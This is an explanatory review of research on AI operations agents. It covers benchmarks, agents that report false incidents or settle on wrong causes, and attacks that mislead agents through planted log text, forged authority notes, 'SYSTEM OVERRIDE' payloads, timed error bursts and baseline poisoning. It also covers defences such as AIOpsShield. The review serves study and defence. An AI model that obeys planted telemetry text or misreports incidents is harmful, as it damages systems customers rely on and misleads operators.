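An operations agent can compensate for a poor alert by investigating it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this. Its benchmark has 90 problems, each a running application with a built-in fault, such as a wrong network port, a failing disk or an overload that sustains itself. The agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to fix the fault. A language model marks the diagnosis against a list of nine questions, and a program checks whether the system has recovered. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's in 95.

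The researchers ran every problem with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances that cleared up by themselves, such as an unrelated component restarting, a slow network or a machine short of resources. Every five minutes, the test software picked two kinds of disturbance at random and ran each for two minutes. The figures below come from three runs of each problem, or 270 runs per condition.

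| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet → noisy | Successful fix, quiet → noisy | Both, quiet → noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

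Stratus is designed for operations work, unlike the two coding agents. Noise reduced correct diagnoses by about ten percentage points for three of the four agent-model pairs. For the fourth, Stratus on Kimi K2.5, the drop was about six runs out of 270 and could be chance. The effect also varied between problems. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded at both tasks in 19 of 39 runs with noise and 11 of 39 without it, though the group is small and the difference may be chance.

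Noise reduced the success rate of fixes much less than that of diagnoses, except for Stratus on Sonnet 4.6. An agent can recover from a wrong diagnosis because it can check whether the failure continues after a fix and, if it does, try another. Depending on the agent and the noise, 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a successful fix. In some of these runs the agent worked out the cause along the way, and in others it applied a standard remedy for the symptom without understanding why it worked.

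The exception fits this explanation. In the quiet condition, Stratus on Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts at a fix after a wrong diagnosis. In the noisy condition it made only 1.6, and Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time. Noise seems to have used up the time Stratus needed to test fixes. Repeated attempts are also riskier in a real company than in a benchmark, because each wrong one changes a system that customers are using.

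### The first plausible anomaly

Clark and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that all the agents tended to take the first plausible anomaly they came across as the cause and stop looking for others.

One fault was a missing setting in the front end of AstronomyShop, the web shop that Pasquini and colleagues also used. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus attributed the fault to a different component, which had a low memory limit, and Claude Code attributed it to the software that collects traces. In the repair phase, Stratus raised the memory limit, which did not restore the missing setting.

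The agents also discarded evidence they had already found. In another problem, a database had the wrong password, and the program that depended on the database kept crashing. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though they had seen that the network connection to the database worked but the login failed. That suggests a password problem and is hard to explain by a lack of memory. In one run, the agent named the command that sets the password as a possible cause several times, but still blamed memory.

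The low memory limits in both examples were part of the application, not noise added by the researchers. Removing the noise would not stop agents from settling on an explanation too early, because any large system has oddities that look like faults. Clark and colleagues contrast the agents with a human engineer, who could pursue several explanations at once, but the benchmark has no human results to compare, and engineers under pressure may also settle too early.

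### Sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym, the agent knows that something is broken and deals with one failure scenario at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) instead puts an agent in charge of a running application for 90 minutes and doesn't tell it when faults begin. The benchmark introduces about sixty faults during the first hour, each lasting four to twelve minutes, so about six are active at any time. Every two minutes, the agent receives all the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to investigate and act.

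The alerts come from 44 typical threshold rules. One fires when more than 10% of requests to the application fail with a server error for a minute. When several faults are active in connected services, an alert often has more than one possible cause. This was true of 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts in the three applications tested.

Each fault is worth one point. The agent gets a third of the point for linking the fault to one of its alerts, another third for also naming the right service and the exact cause, and the last third for also repairing the fault before it ends by itself. The total score is the average across faults, as a percentage. The table shows selected results, averaged over the three applications.

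| Method | Model | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
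| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Runbook, which came second, uses no AI, only a fixed table that assigns one action to each alert rule, such as a rollback when errors rise. Keep-agent, the winner, groups alerts with fixed rules and uses a language model only to diagnose the problem and choose the repair. RAG uses the same instructions, data and model as Keep-agent, but the model also groups the alerts. RAG scored 23.5 and Keep-agent scored 41.3. On GPT-5.6 Luna the gap was wider, at 8.2 against 31.3. Simple software seems to have been better than these models at sorting alerts by the component they name.

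The agents repaired almost no faults, partly because of the time limits. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, tried three changes that failed or that the benchmark's safety rules rejected, and reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault ended, too late to count. Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct on shorter schedules in which faults stayed until the end. ReAct repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full benchmark. The shorter runs differed from the full benchmark in several other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of having many faults at once.

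Time was one problem, but agents also often chose the wrong remedy for the right service. Running on Kimi K2.5, ReAct made 46 changes, 44 of them for faults it never repaired.

The benchmark gives only weak evidence that some agents made things worse for users. Compared with a run in which no agent acted, slow and failed requests rose by about 50% with RAG on Kimi K2.5 and by 32% with Codex. But they also rose by 24% with OpsMem, a diagnosis method that made only five changes in three runs, so much of the difference is probably variation between runs.

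### Newer results and healthy systems

None of these tests used the strongest models of December 2026. SREGym's models date from early in the year, and Tian and colleagues deliberately chose cheaper ones, with a budget under $8 per run. Newer products may do better. According to Clark and colleagues, Datadog and the makers of the coding agent Devin reported SREGym results for products they released in October 2026.

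Strong models did worse on another 2026 benchmark, Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, which Gong, Choi and colleagues built with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. It has 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services. The best models found the root cause 25% of the time, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal sells its own AI for this work, so it benefits when general-purpose models score low. The best agent in SREGym was right 72.6% of the time, but differences in incidents and marking probably explain much of that gap.

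The benchmark systems are also small. The largest application in either SREGym or SRE-Marathon has about 40 services, while big internet companies run thousands. SRE-Marathon has 44 alert rules, compared with more than 200,000 at Company-X.

In benchmarks such as SREGym and SRE-Marathon, something is nearly always broken. Every SREGym problem contains a real failure, and SRE-Marathon has about six active at once. An agent loses little there by assuming that every alert is real. In production, where most alerts may be false, the same agent would keep reporting causes for incidents that never happened.

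Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, asked four agents three questions each about a web shop with no fault. Codex and one version of HolmesGPT, an agent for operations work, each reported a false incident in two of the three runs, and the other two never did. Codex blamed old connection errors on a component that had restarted 74 minutes earlier. HolmesGPT tried to check whether the checkout service was responding, but the check failed because a program was missing from the agent's own working folder. The agent concluded that the checkout was down and described the effects on several other services.

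Twelve runs are too few for a reliable rate, and Dalal and colleagues work for Causely, which sells a product to prevent such errors. Still, their results show how much work a false alarm can cause. Claude Code reported no false incidents, but it used 909,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question on the healthy system, about seven times as many as when there was a fault to find. If false alarms outnumber real incidents ten to one, as in the web shop calculation, an agent like this would use nearly all its tokens on false alarms.

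## Can an attacker mislead the agent with events and numbers alone?

An attacker can mislead the agent with events and numbers alone, but has less control than with planted text. By causing events or changing numbers, an attacker can start an investigation, bury a real alert or make a fault look normal. They can't tell the agent to install a particular package, so the harm is limited to fixes the agent would come up with by itself. Researchers have tested these attacks much more on older detectors than on language-model agents.

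| Attack | Least access the attacker needs | Evidence on automated systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause an alert at a chosen moment | An ordinary visitor's | Tests on language-model agents |
| Flood the alert stream | An ordinary visitor's, if visitors' actions can set off alerts | No direct test on an agent |
| Shift a learned baseline | An ordinary visitor's, if the baseline counts visitors' requests | Tests on older detectors |
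| Submit false measurements | Control of a sensor or its connection, or an ingest key | One small test on language models |
| Suppress telemetry | Control of a machine or of the path its data takes | Descriptions of the threat |

### Alerts at a chosen moment

The burst of failed requests that activates an agent also gives it a real problem to explain. When Pasquini and colleagues tested override prompts, the agent often ignored the planted text and diagnosed the flood of errors instead, so the attacker's requests still determined what it investigated. These runs are the closest thing to a measurement of how events affect an agent without persuasive text, but the researchers were testing the prompts and don't report whether any of the resulting fixes would have done harm.

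Timing could make such a burst more dangerous. Suppose the web shop releases a security patch at noon, and an attacker notices and causes a wave of server errors five minutes later. Every record the agent reads would be accurate, and a rise in errors right after a release is a good reason to roll it back. But the rollback would reopen the security hole. This case is hypothetical, but Runbook, the fixed table of responses in SRE-Marathon, also prescribes a rollback when errors rise.

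Random disturbances made most of the agents in SREGym worse at diagnosis, and disturbances that an attacker chose and timed might do more damage. But an outsider can't cause many of the benchmark's disturbances, such as the restart of an unrelated component.

### Burying a real alert

An attacker can also cause so many alerts that nobody looks at the one that matters. In the earlier web shop calculation, about 109 alerts a week included 9.5 real ones. If an attacker triggers rules from outside to add 1,000 alerts, the detector still catches the same incidents, but its precision falls from 9% to below 1%.

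A language model can read a flood of alerts cheaply. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 took about 6 seconds per alert, and a call to any of the models cost less than one cent. Ten thousand extra alerts would take Gemini 4 about 17 hours one at a time, or much less in parallel, and cost at most $90.

The more serious problem is that the models also close real alerts. Without any flood, they closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed them an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the earlier detection stage had caught, 12 to 17 disappeared from the analysts' queue altogether. A company that responds to flooding by letting a model close alerts may therefore lose real ones even if the model handles the flood well. Canale didn't test a deliberate flood, so it is unknown whether one would make the model's judgement worse.

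### Raising the baseline

Some monitoring software learns what is normal from recent data, so an attacker can train it to treat abnormal readings as normal. Suppose the shop's software keeps a baseline for errors per minute, which starts at 100, and raises an alert when a reading exceeds 1.5 times the baseline. After each reading, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards that reading.

The attacker sends enough failing requests to keep every reading at 1.4 times the current baseline *b*, just below the alert threshold. The next baseline is 0.9*b* + 0.1 × 1.4*b* = 1.04*b*, so the baseline grows by 4% at each step. Starting from 100, it reaches 100 × 1.04^30, or about 324, after 30 steps.

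| Steps | Baseline | Level that triggers an alert | Attacker's next reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 140 |
| 10 | 148 | 222 | 207 |
| 20 | 219 | 329 | 307 |
| 30 | 324 | 487 | 454 |

If each step is a minute, the software now raises no alert at 480 errors a minute, more than three times the level that would have set one off half an hour earlier. If ordinary visitors cause 100 errors a minute throughout, the attacker needs about 4,850 failing requests in total, which one computer can easily send. If failed logins count as errors, the attacker can then guess more than 380 passwords a minute without setting off an alert.

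An outsider normally can't see the baseline or the alert rule, and a wrong guess may set off an alert. A cautious attacker who stays at 1.2 times the baseline raises it by 2% per step and still passes 324, but after 60 steps instead of 30. Once the attacker stops, the baseline falls back to about 178 within ten minutes.

This kind of attack is much older than language-model agents. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied an anomaly detector for a network that links American universities. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to learn how traffic on different links usually rises and falls together, and flagged departures from that pattern. The attacker controlled one of the network's 12 nodes and wanted to hide a later flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. For a week beforehand,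 the attacker sent extra traffic of widely varying volume along the same route, so that the pattern the detector learned included large swings there.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated three schemes in which an attacker adds traffic to a network route to mislead an attack detector. The detector missed 4% of attacks on clean data and 24% after the attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the route. A slower scheme, called Boiling Frog, increased the volume by 5% each week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The paper also presented a defence developed for this type of detector.

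### Newer detectors

Poisoning still works on some modern detectors, but its effect varies a lot. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. They mixed recordings of attacks into training data that was supposed to be normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. Detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours were affected most, probably because a planted attack gives later attacks a close neighbour that counts as normal. A detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it withstood poisoning. The attacker needs access to stored training data, which an ordinary visitor doesn't have.

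PCA was among the more stable methods in these tests, although Rubinstein and colleagues had defeated it with modest amounts of extra traffic. Much of the difference is probably due to the attacks, because Rubinstein and colleagues designed their traffic to distort PCA, while Ozbek and colleagues used general contamination that wasn't tailored to the detector. A method that tolerates general contamination may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

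A detector that keeps learning can adapt to genuine changes in a system, but the continued learning also gives an attacker more chances to influence it. *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion detector of this kind, which replays old examples to avoid forgetting them. The paper acknowledges that this replay makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning, though the detector still detected attacks well in the paper's own poisoning test.

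Some systems add a drift detector, which warns when incoming data no longer resembles what the model learned from, but these detectors do not reliably reveal poisoning. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of detectors for networks of connected devices, the number of drift warnings varied with the model and with the type and amount of poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors. A company therefore has to test the classifier and the drift detector together.

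### False measurements

An attacker who can write to a sensor's data can skip the gradual approach and report any numbers. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests how language models respond to this. The system used a conventional program to track electricity demand in Germany and adjust generation, and a language model to explain each adjustment to the operators in one sentence. The researchers raised ten consecutive demand readings by 600 megawatts, as an attacker might through a compromised sensor or by altering data in transit.

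The program's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each wrote ten explanations during the attack, and none of the models questioned the readings or suggested checking them. At the last false reading, GPT-4o described the program's reaction as a routine response to a small rise in demand.

The 0 out of 30 result was measured on language models with no persuasive text involved, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The program's estimates were wrong by about 400 megawatts on average, so the false readings were only a little outside its normal error. Each explanation covered a single moment, which hid the run of ten high readings, and Raval and colleagues prompted the models to focus on practical implications and "not the math". They tried only one size of error and didn't check whether a simple statistical test would have caught it.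 The models were also old, and they explained another program's decisions instead of investigating a fault themselves.

False reports could also influence an agent that learns from statistics about its own work. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often each has worked in the past. An attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one. The paper doesn't test this attack. The attacker would need to be able to write to the stream of reports. A public ingest key might be enough if the agent counts events submitted with it, but otherwise the attacker would probably have to break into something first.

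### Missing telemetry

Suppressing telemetry usually takes more access than adding to it. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken into some machines on a network. The attacker can then drop, delay or alter part of the telemetry, or replay old data, to obscure the network's true state.

Missing data can easily look like a sign that nothing is wrong. An alert rule that fires when a machine reports more than 100 errors a minute won't fire if the machine reports nothing. An agent that searches the logs for errors and finds none may conclude that the service is healthy, even though the logs never arrived.

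An outsider with the ingest key may be able to suppress telemetry indirectly. If the monitoring service discards events above a quota, the outsider could use up the quota with junk events, and the service would then discard genuine errors.

### Automated cyber-defence agents

Before language-model agents became common, researchers trained network defenders with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Many of these defenders take only numbers as input, so an attacker can mislead them only through events and measurements.

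In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) trained such a defender on a simulated network of ten machines. Its task was to stop an intruder from stealing valuable files. It received counts of events such as file transfers, web requests and failed connections, and it could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. Against an intruder who used known techniques, the best version learned to let the theft happen in the decoy network, where the files were fake.

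The researchers then trained the same version against an intruder who still tried to steal the files but varied the known techniques with actions that resembled ordinary user activity. The defender did not learn a useful strategy, and the intruder stole the real files most of the time. The intruder never edited the defender's data directly. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider direct editing unrealistic because cryptography can protect logs, whereas an intruder can always create genuine but misleading events.

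Burbano's *WIP*, the abstract of a work-in-progress talk, analyses an attacker who has partly compromised the defence agent and wants to steer its responses. The aim is to identify which components would give an attacker the most influence, so that defenders can protect those first. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker in the version that Burbano and co-authors published in 2025 can create or change signals such as logs and alerts at will.

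The attackers in both studies have privileged access. Molina-Markham and colleagues' intruder runs software with elevated rights on machines inside the network, and Burbano's attacker has compromised part of the defence. Neither study shows what a visitor to a website could achieve.

The 2021 result also doesn't carry over directly to operations agents, because the intruder interfered while the defender was learning. Companies that buy a language-model agent don't normally train it on their own networks. The closest equivalent is an agent that keeps notes on past incidents, since false incidents could shape what it does later. *Trident* (2026) found that newer reinforcement-learning defenders are still brittle. In one simulated environment, an attacker that used a small language model to plan cut the defender's reward by more than 99%. However, that attacker mostly outmanoeuvred the defenders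 and did not try to falsify what they saw.

### What a text filter leaves behind

Removing untrusted text doesn't stop these attacks because they mislead the agent with events and numbers. The filter that Pasquini and colleagues built replaces a planted username with a neutral label such as "User#12", but the log still records a failed login. A hundred failed logins would therefore still raise the alert. The filter shouldn't remove the events too, because that would hide real faults.

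The filter stopped every attack in their tests, but they counted an attack as successful only if the agent recommended the planted fix. If the agent had reacted badly to the burst of errors in some other way, they would have counted that as a success for the filter.

### Defences in the signal

One defence is to limit how much any single source can contribute to a measurement. If the web shop counts at most five errors a minute from each network address, the attacker in the baseline example needs 8 addresses at the start and 71 after 30 steps. That stops someone with one computer, but not someone who controls many hijacked ones. The limit can also hide a real fault that affects many people behind one shared address, such as an office's. A less strict version keeps the full count and warns when one source dominates it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this check and give the example of a single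 customer or key that accounts for 90% of a tool's bad results.

A more robust baseline, such as the median of the last 60 one-minute readings, is harder to move than a moving average. The median is the middle value, so it stays at 100 until half of the readings come from the attack. An attacker who sends readings of 1.4 times the current median raises it to 140 after 31 minutes and 196 after 62, when the moving average would have reached about 1,138. The median slows the attack but doesn't stop it, and it also adapts more slowly to genuine changes.

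The software can also check the baseline itself. A rule that fires when the baseline is at least 50% higher than at the same hour a week earlier would catch the attack at step 11. It would miss an increase of 5% a week, as in the Boiling Frog attack. A fixed ceiling would eventually catch that too, but engineers would have to raise it as the business grows.

Bilal and colleagues propose detecting false measurements by checking whether metrics, logs and traces are consistent with each other. They warn that related sensors can agree and still be wrong.

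Missing data needs its own alert, such as one that fires when a machine that normally reports every minute has been silent for several minutes. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) argues that agents need information about coverage so that they can tell whether silence means that all is well, that something isn't being monitored, or that data was lost. To catch partial losses, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events a program sent with those the monitoring service received. A compromised machine can defeat both checks by continuing to send normal-looking readings and under-reporting how many events it produced.

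## Can planted text be detected or removed before the agent reads it?

Detectors miss almost all planted text that reads like operations advice. Removing everything an outsider could have written works much better and stopped every attack when Pasquini and colleagues tested it. But their test couldn't show whether the defence had missed any fields. Removal also discards details that an engineer sometimes needs.

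### What detectors catch

An injection detector is a program, usually a small language model, that labels text as safe or malicious before the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues tested three on false diagnoses: Prompt Shields, a Microsoft service; Prompt Guard 2, an open model from Meta; and DataSentinel, a research method that trains a language model against simulated attackers. Each detector checked every line that the agent's tools returned. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 missed every false diagnosis, and DataSentinel missed 85% of them.

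None of the three flagged a clean line, which the paper calls perfect precision. This means little for Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2, which never flagged anything.

*LogJack* found much the same with payloads that contained commands. Of 32 payloads, Microsoft's filter caught one, which included the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open classifier caught one and also flagged a harmless control record. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so the logs bypassed it.

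Some of the models under attack were better than the filters at detecting the injection. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it in 128 of 160 trials, although Llama 3.3 70B never did. A large model can compare a suspicious line with the rest of the investigation, which probably helps. But by then the model has already read the text, and detecting the injection doesn't by itself stop the model from acting on it.

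### Why operations advice looks harmless

Prompt Guard 2 labels text as malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's description of the model. The first version also had a category for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Prompt Shields* describes a detector with a similar target, hidden instructions meant to gain control over the model's session.

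The username that blames the web shop's database and recommends an older version doesn't override anything, so a detector that lets it through is working correctly by these definitions. Koetzle and Pasquini also say that the detectors aren't broken, and that false diagnoses are too different from the attacks the detectors were trained on.

A detector trained to flag repair advice would also flag legitimate tickets, runbooks and notes on past incidents, which contain a lot of it. A program that receives only the text cannot determine whether the sentence about the database is useful advice an engineer wrote in a ticket or an attack a visitor typed into a login form.

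The log format seems to hide payloads too. *LogJack* reports that all the filters it tested detected the same payloads once they were extracted from their log entries. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently make a planted command look like routine output. Meta recommends training *Llama Prompt Guard 2* further on data from the application it will protect. That might help it detect payloads in log entries, but it wouldn't help with planted advice worded exactly as an engineer might write it.

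Another approach is to check whether a piece of text, or the action it leads to, is related to the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter in which a language model removes injected instructions unrelated to the original request. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, train the agent itself to check that each action follows from the user's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, this kept the success rate of every attack they tried below 10%.

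Both methods are suited to stopping an attacker who wants the agent to send money while it summarises email. They look much weaker against a false diagnosis. If the task is to find out why logins are failing and fix it, a planted claim that the database version is at fault is relevant to the task, and so is rolling back to an older version. This weakness is a prediction, because neither method has a published test on telemetry.

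### The cost of a more sensitive detector

Detectors that catch more injections tend to raise many more false alarms. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested several on types of attack they had not been trained on. Prompt Guard 2 detected 37.3% of indirect injections. ProtectAI's detector found 8% of them and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless text. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless text.

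The same paper used a general language model as the detector and varied only the wording of its instructions. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11%, with false alarms on 1.4% of harmless text, to 93%, with false alarms on 18.9%. If one in 1,000 tool outputs contained planted text, only about one alarm in 200 would be real with the wording that caught 93%.

A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on machine output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. Stopping the agent at each alarm would have ended 69.1% of its tasks early. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of those outputs. Even at 0.6%, an agent that reads 35 outputs in a long investigation would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms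 were independent.

### Telling the model what to distrust

Developers can also leave the planted text in place and warn the model about it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* compared four set-ups for GPT-4o mini, the first without any defence:

- *Naive*: the prompt contains the log fields as they are.
- *Structured*: tags surround each field, and the prompt states that field values are untrusted data.
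- *Sanitized*: the structured prompt, plus a filter that replaces suspicious phrases with a marker.
- *Constrained*: the structured prompt, plus a fixed set of permitted answers. It doesn't include the phrase filter.

Average attack success fell from 26.6% with the naive set-up to 11.8% with the constrained one. These averages cover four kinds of planted text, one of which failed on every task. A real attacker would choose the kind that worked best, so the table also gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each task.

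| Set-up | Average success | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Sanitized | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Constrained | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Against the strongest attacks, the constrained set-up is no better overall than the sanitized one, and it does worse on labels than structured prompting alone. The worse labelling is due to forged authority, a note made to look as if it came from the security team. This attack got 15% of malicious entries (about 18 of 120) labelled benign with structured prompting and 33% (about 40 of 120) with the constrained set-up, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

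According to the paper, limiting the model's answers takes effect too late, after the model has read the forged note and given it weight. The narrow choice then tips more decisions towards "benign". The phrase filter removes some of the notes before the model reads them, which explains why the constrained set-up did worse than the sanitized one. This only partly explains the gap with structured prompting, which also lets the forged note through. The difference there has to come from the restriction on answers. Perhaps a model forced to pick a label sometimes picks the wrong one when it would otherwise have written that the note and the evidence conflict. The paper lists "suspicious" among the permitted labels in one place but describes a binary choice in another, so it's hard to know how much room the model had to hedge.

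Each condition also included 80 harmless entries to detect a defence that calls everything malicious, but the results tables cover only the malicious entries. A defence could therefore have lowered attack success partly by making the model more suspicious of all entries.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in prompt rules. The researchers told models to refuse any request outside a stated scope, such as one for a web address not on an approved list. Every model followed the rules when the attacker typed the request directly, but results varied by model when the attack came through data.

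Combining several defences works better. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks, which cut the success rate of attacks on security logs by 90.4%, to 8.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Replacing whatever an outsider can write

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, makes no attempt to judge whether text is malicious. It finds the fields that outsiders can write to and replaces whatever is in them. The preparation takes four steps:

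1. The crawler from AIOpsDoom, the team's attack tool, lists the application's inputs, and the defenders can add others that they know of from the source code.
2. AIOpsDoom's fuzzer sends a harmless marker, a unique string such as "CANARY", through all of them.
3. The tool searches the application's logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including simple variations such as a change of case or a common encoding. Every field where the marker turns up is tainted.
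4. For each kind of tainted record, the tool derives a template that separates the tainted field from the rest.

The last step is easy for strictly structured records, because an ordinary program can read the fields. For looser log messages, a language model writes a *regular expression*, a pattern that matches text of a certain form. An attacker's text may contain characters that the marker doesn't, so the tool gives the model five versions of the record with random strings in the marker's place and asks for one pattern that matches them all. It then checks that the pattern isolates the marker, and sends the model an error message if it doesn't. Outsiders can't interfere with this preparation because it takes place before the application is open to them.

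The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield sits between the agent and the telemetry. When a record matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value in the record with a placeholder.

The failed login at the web shop would go through the process like this:

| Stage | Log entry |
| --- | --- |
| Marker test | 14:02:11 WARN login failed: unknown user CANARY from 192.0.2.4 |
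| Template | [time] WARN login failed: unknown user [username, untrusted] from [address] |
| Attack, as logged | 03:15:40 WARN login failed: unknown user [a sentence that blames the database and recommends an older version] from 198.51.100.7 |
| Attack, as the agent reads it | 03:15:40 WARN login failed: unknown user User#12 from 198.51.100.7 |

The agent still learns that a login failed, when it happened, where it came from and that the username doesn't exist, but it no longer sees the attacker's explanation or remedy.

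Each value keeps the same placeholder across log entries and investigations. If a username appears in 500 entries, it is User#12 in all of them, so the agent can still tell an attack on one account from an attack on 500. The original logs are unchanged, and an engineer can look up the text that User#12 replaced.

In an earlier version of the paper, the tool also puts the original values back into the agent's finished report. Pasquini and colleagues warn against doing this when another agent will read the report, because the payload would then reach that agent.

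### What the perfect score leaves open

Pasquini and colleagues reran the attacks from their main trials, so the perfect score is good evidence that the templates work on the fields they cover. It is much weaker evidence that they cover every field, because the defence and the attack used the same crawler and fuzzer. If the crawler missed a field during preparation, it would probably have missed it during the attack too.

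Finding every log field that can carry planted text is hard because some messages appear only under unusual conditions. For example, a shop might log a customer's full search query only when the database times out, so a marker test on a healthy system would never produce that entry. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage, because the defender knows the source code and the attacker usually doesn't. That knowledge does help, but the defender still has to find every such field, since an attacker needs only one that was missed.

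The patterns can fail too. Pasquini and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the patterns will be correct for every possible input, and recommend that a person check them. The paper's example pattern accepts any character in a username except a line break. If a program writes line breaks to its log without escaping them, an entry that contains one might not match the pattern, in which case its text would reach the agent. It is therefore still worth escaping log entries first, which is the old remedy for forged ones.

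Replacing tainted values works well for records that a program composes around a visitor's input. It works poorly for error trackers with public ingest keys, because an outsider with the key can write nearly the whole record. Replacing every tainted value in a fake Sentry error would stop the attack, but doing the same to genuine errors would leave a coding agent with almost no information to work with.

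### After a software release

AIOpsShield depends on an application's telemetry being fixed and known before deployment, but telemetry can change with every release. If a developer rewords "unknown user" as "no such account", the entry no longer matches the old template, so AIOpsShield passes it on unchanged, with the attacker's sentence in it. This causes no visible failure, so nobody has a reason to notice.

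A company could rerun the marker test as part of each release. The process is mostly automated, but it depends on the crawler finding new forms and on someone checking the new patterns.

A stricter design would withhold every record that matches no known template. The tool would then need templates for all records, including those without tainted fields. The agent also would not see a new kind of error message until somebody wrote a template for it. This would do the most harm in the hours after a release, when new errors are most likely and the agent most needs to read them. A compromise might be to pass on only the time, the service and the error code from an unfamiliar record.

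### What the agent loses

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether AIOpsShield makes an agent less useful when there is no attack. They ran a Flash agent on GPT-4.1 three times on each of twelve AIOpsLab tasks, both with and without the shield. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. They conclude that the loss is negligible, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats that sanitization blocked the attacks "without hurting normal performance".

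The data support a weaker conclusion. The agent never solved five of the twelve tasks in either condition, so those tasks couldn't have shown a loss. They include all three "analysis" tasks, which require a diagnosis, the skill that missing information seems most likely to affect. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the shield's effect ranges from about 26 percentage points worse to 20 points better. But the results were identical on eleven of the twelve tasks, which suggests that any effect on these particular tasks is small.

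But the tasks cover only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user. Visitor input causes neither, so the agent didn't need to read any. Visitor input can cause other incidents. For example, an unusual character in a customer's name can crash the checkout, and one very long search query can slow down a whole service.

With stable placeholders, the agent could still notice that every crash involves Name#7. It couldn't tell what is odd about that name, and might recommend a restart when the fix is to handle the character properly. A placeholder could include a few facts about the value it replaces, such as its length and whether it contains anything other than letters. That would help with these two examples and leave an attacker little room for a message, though an engineer might want other details.

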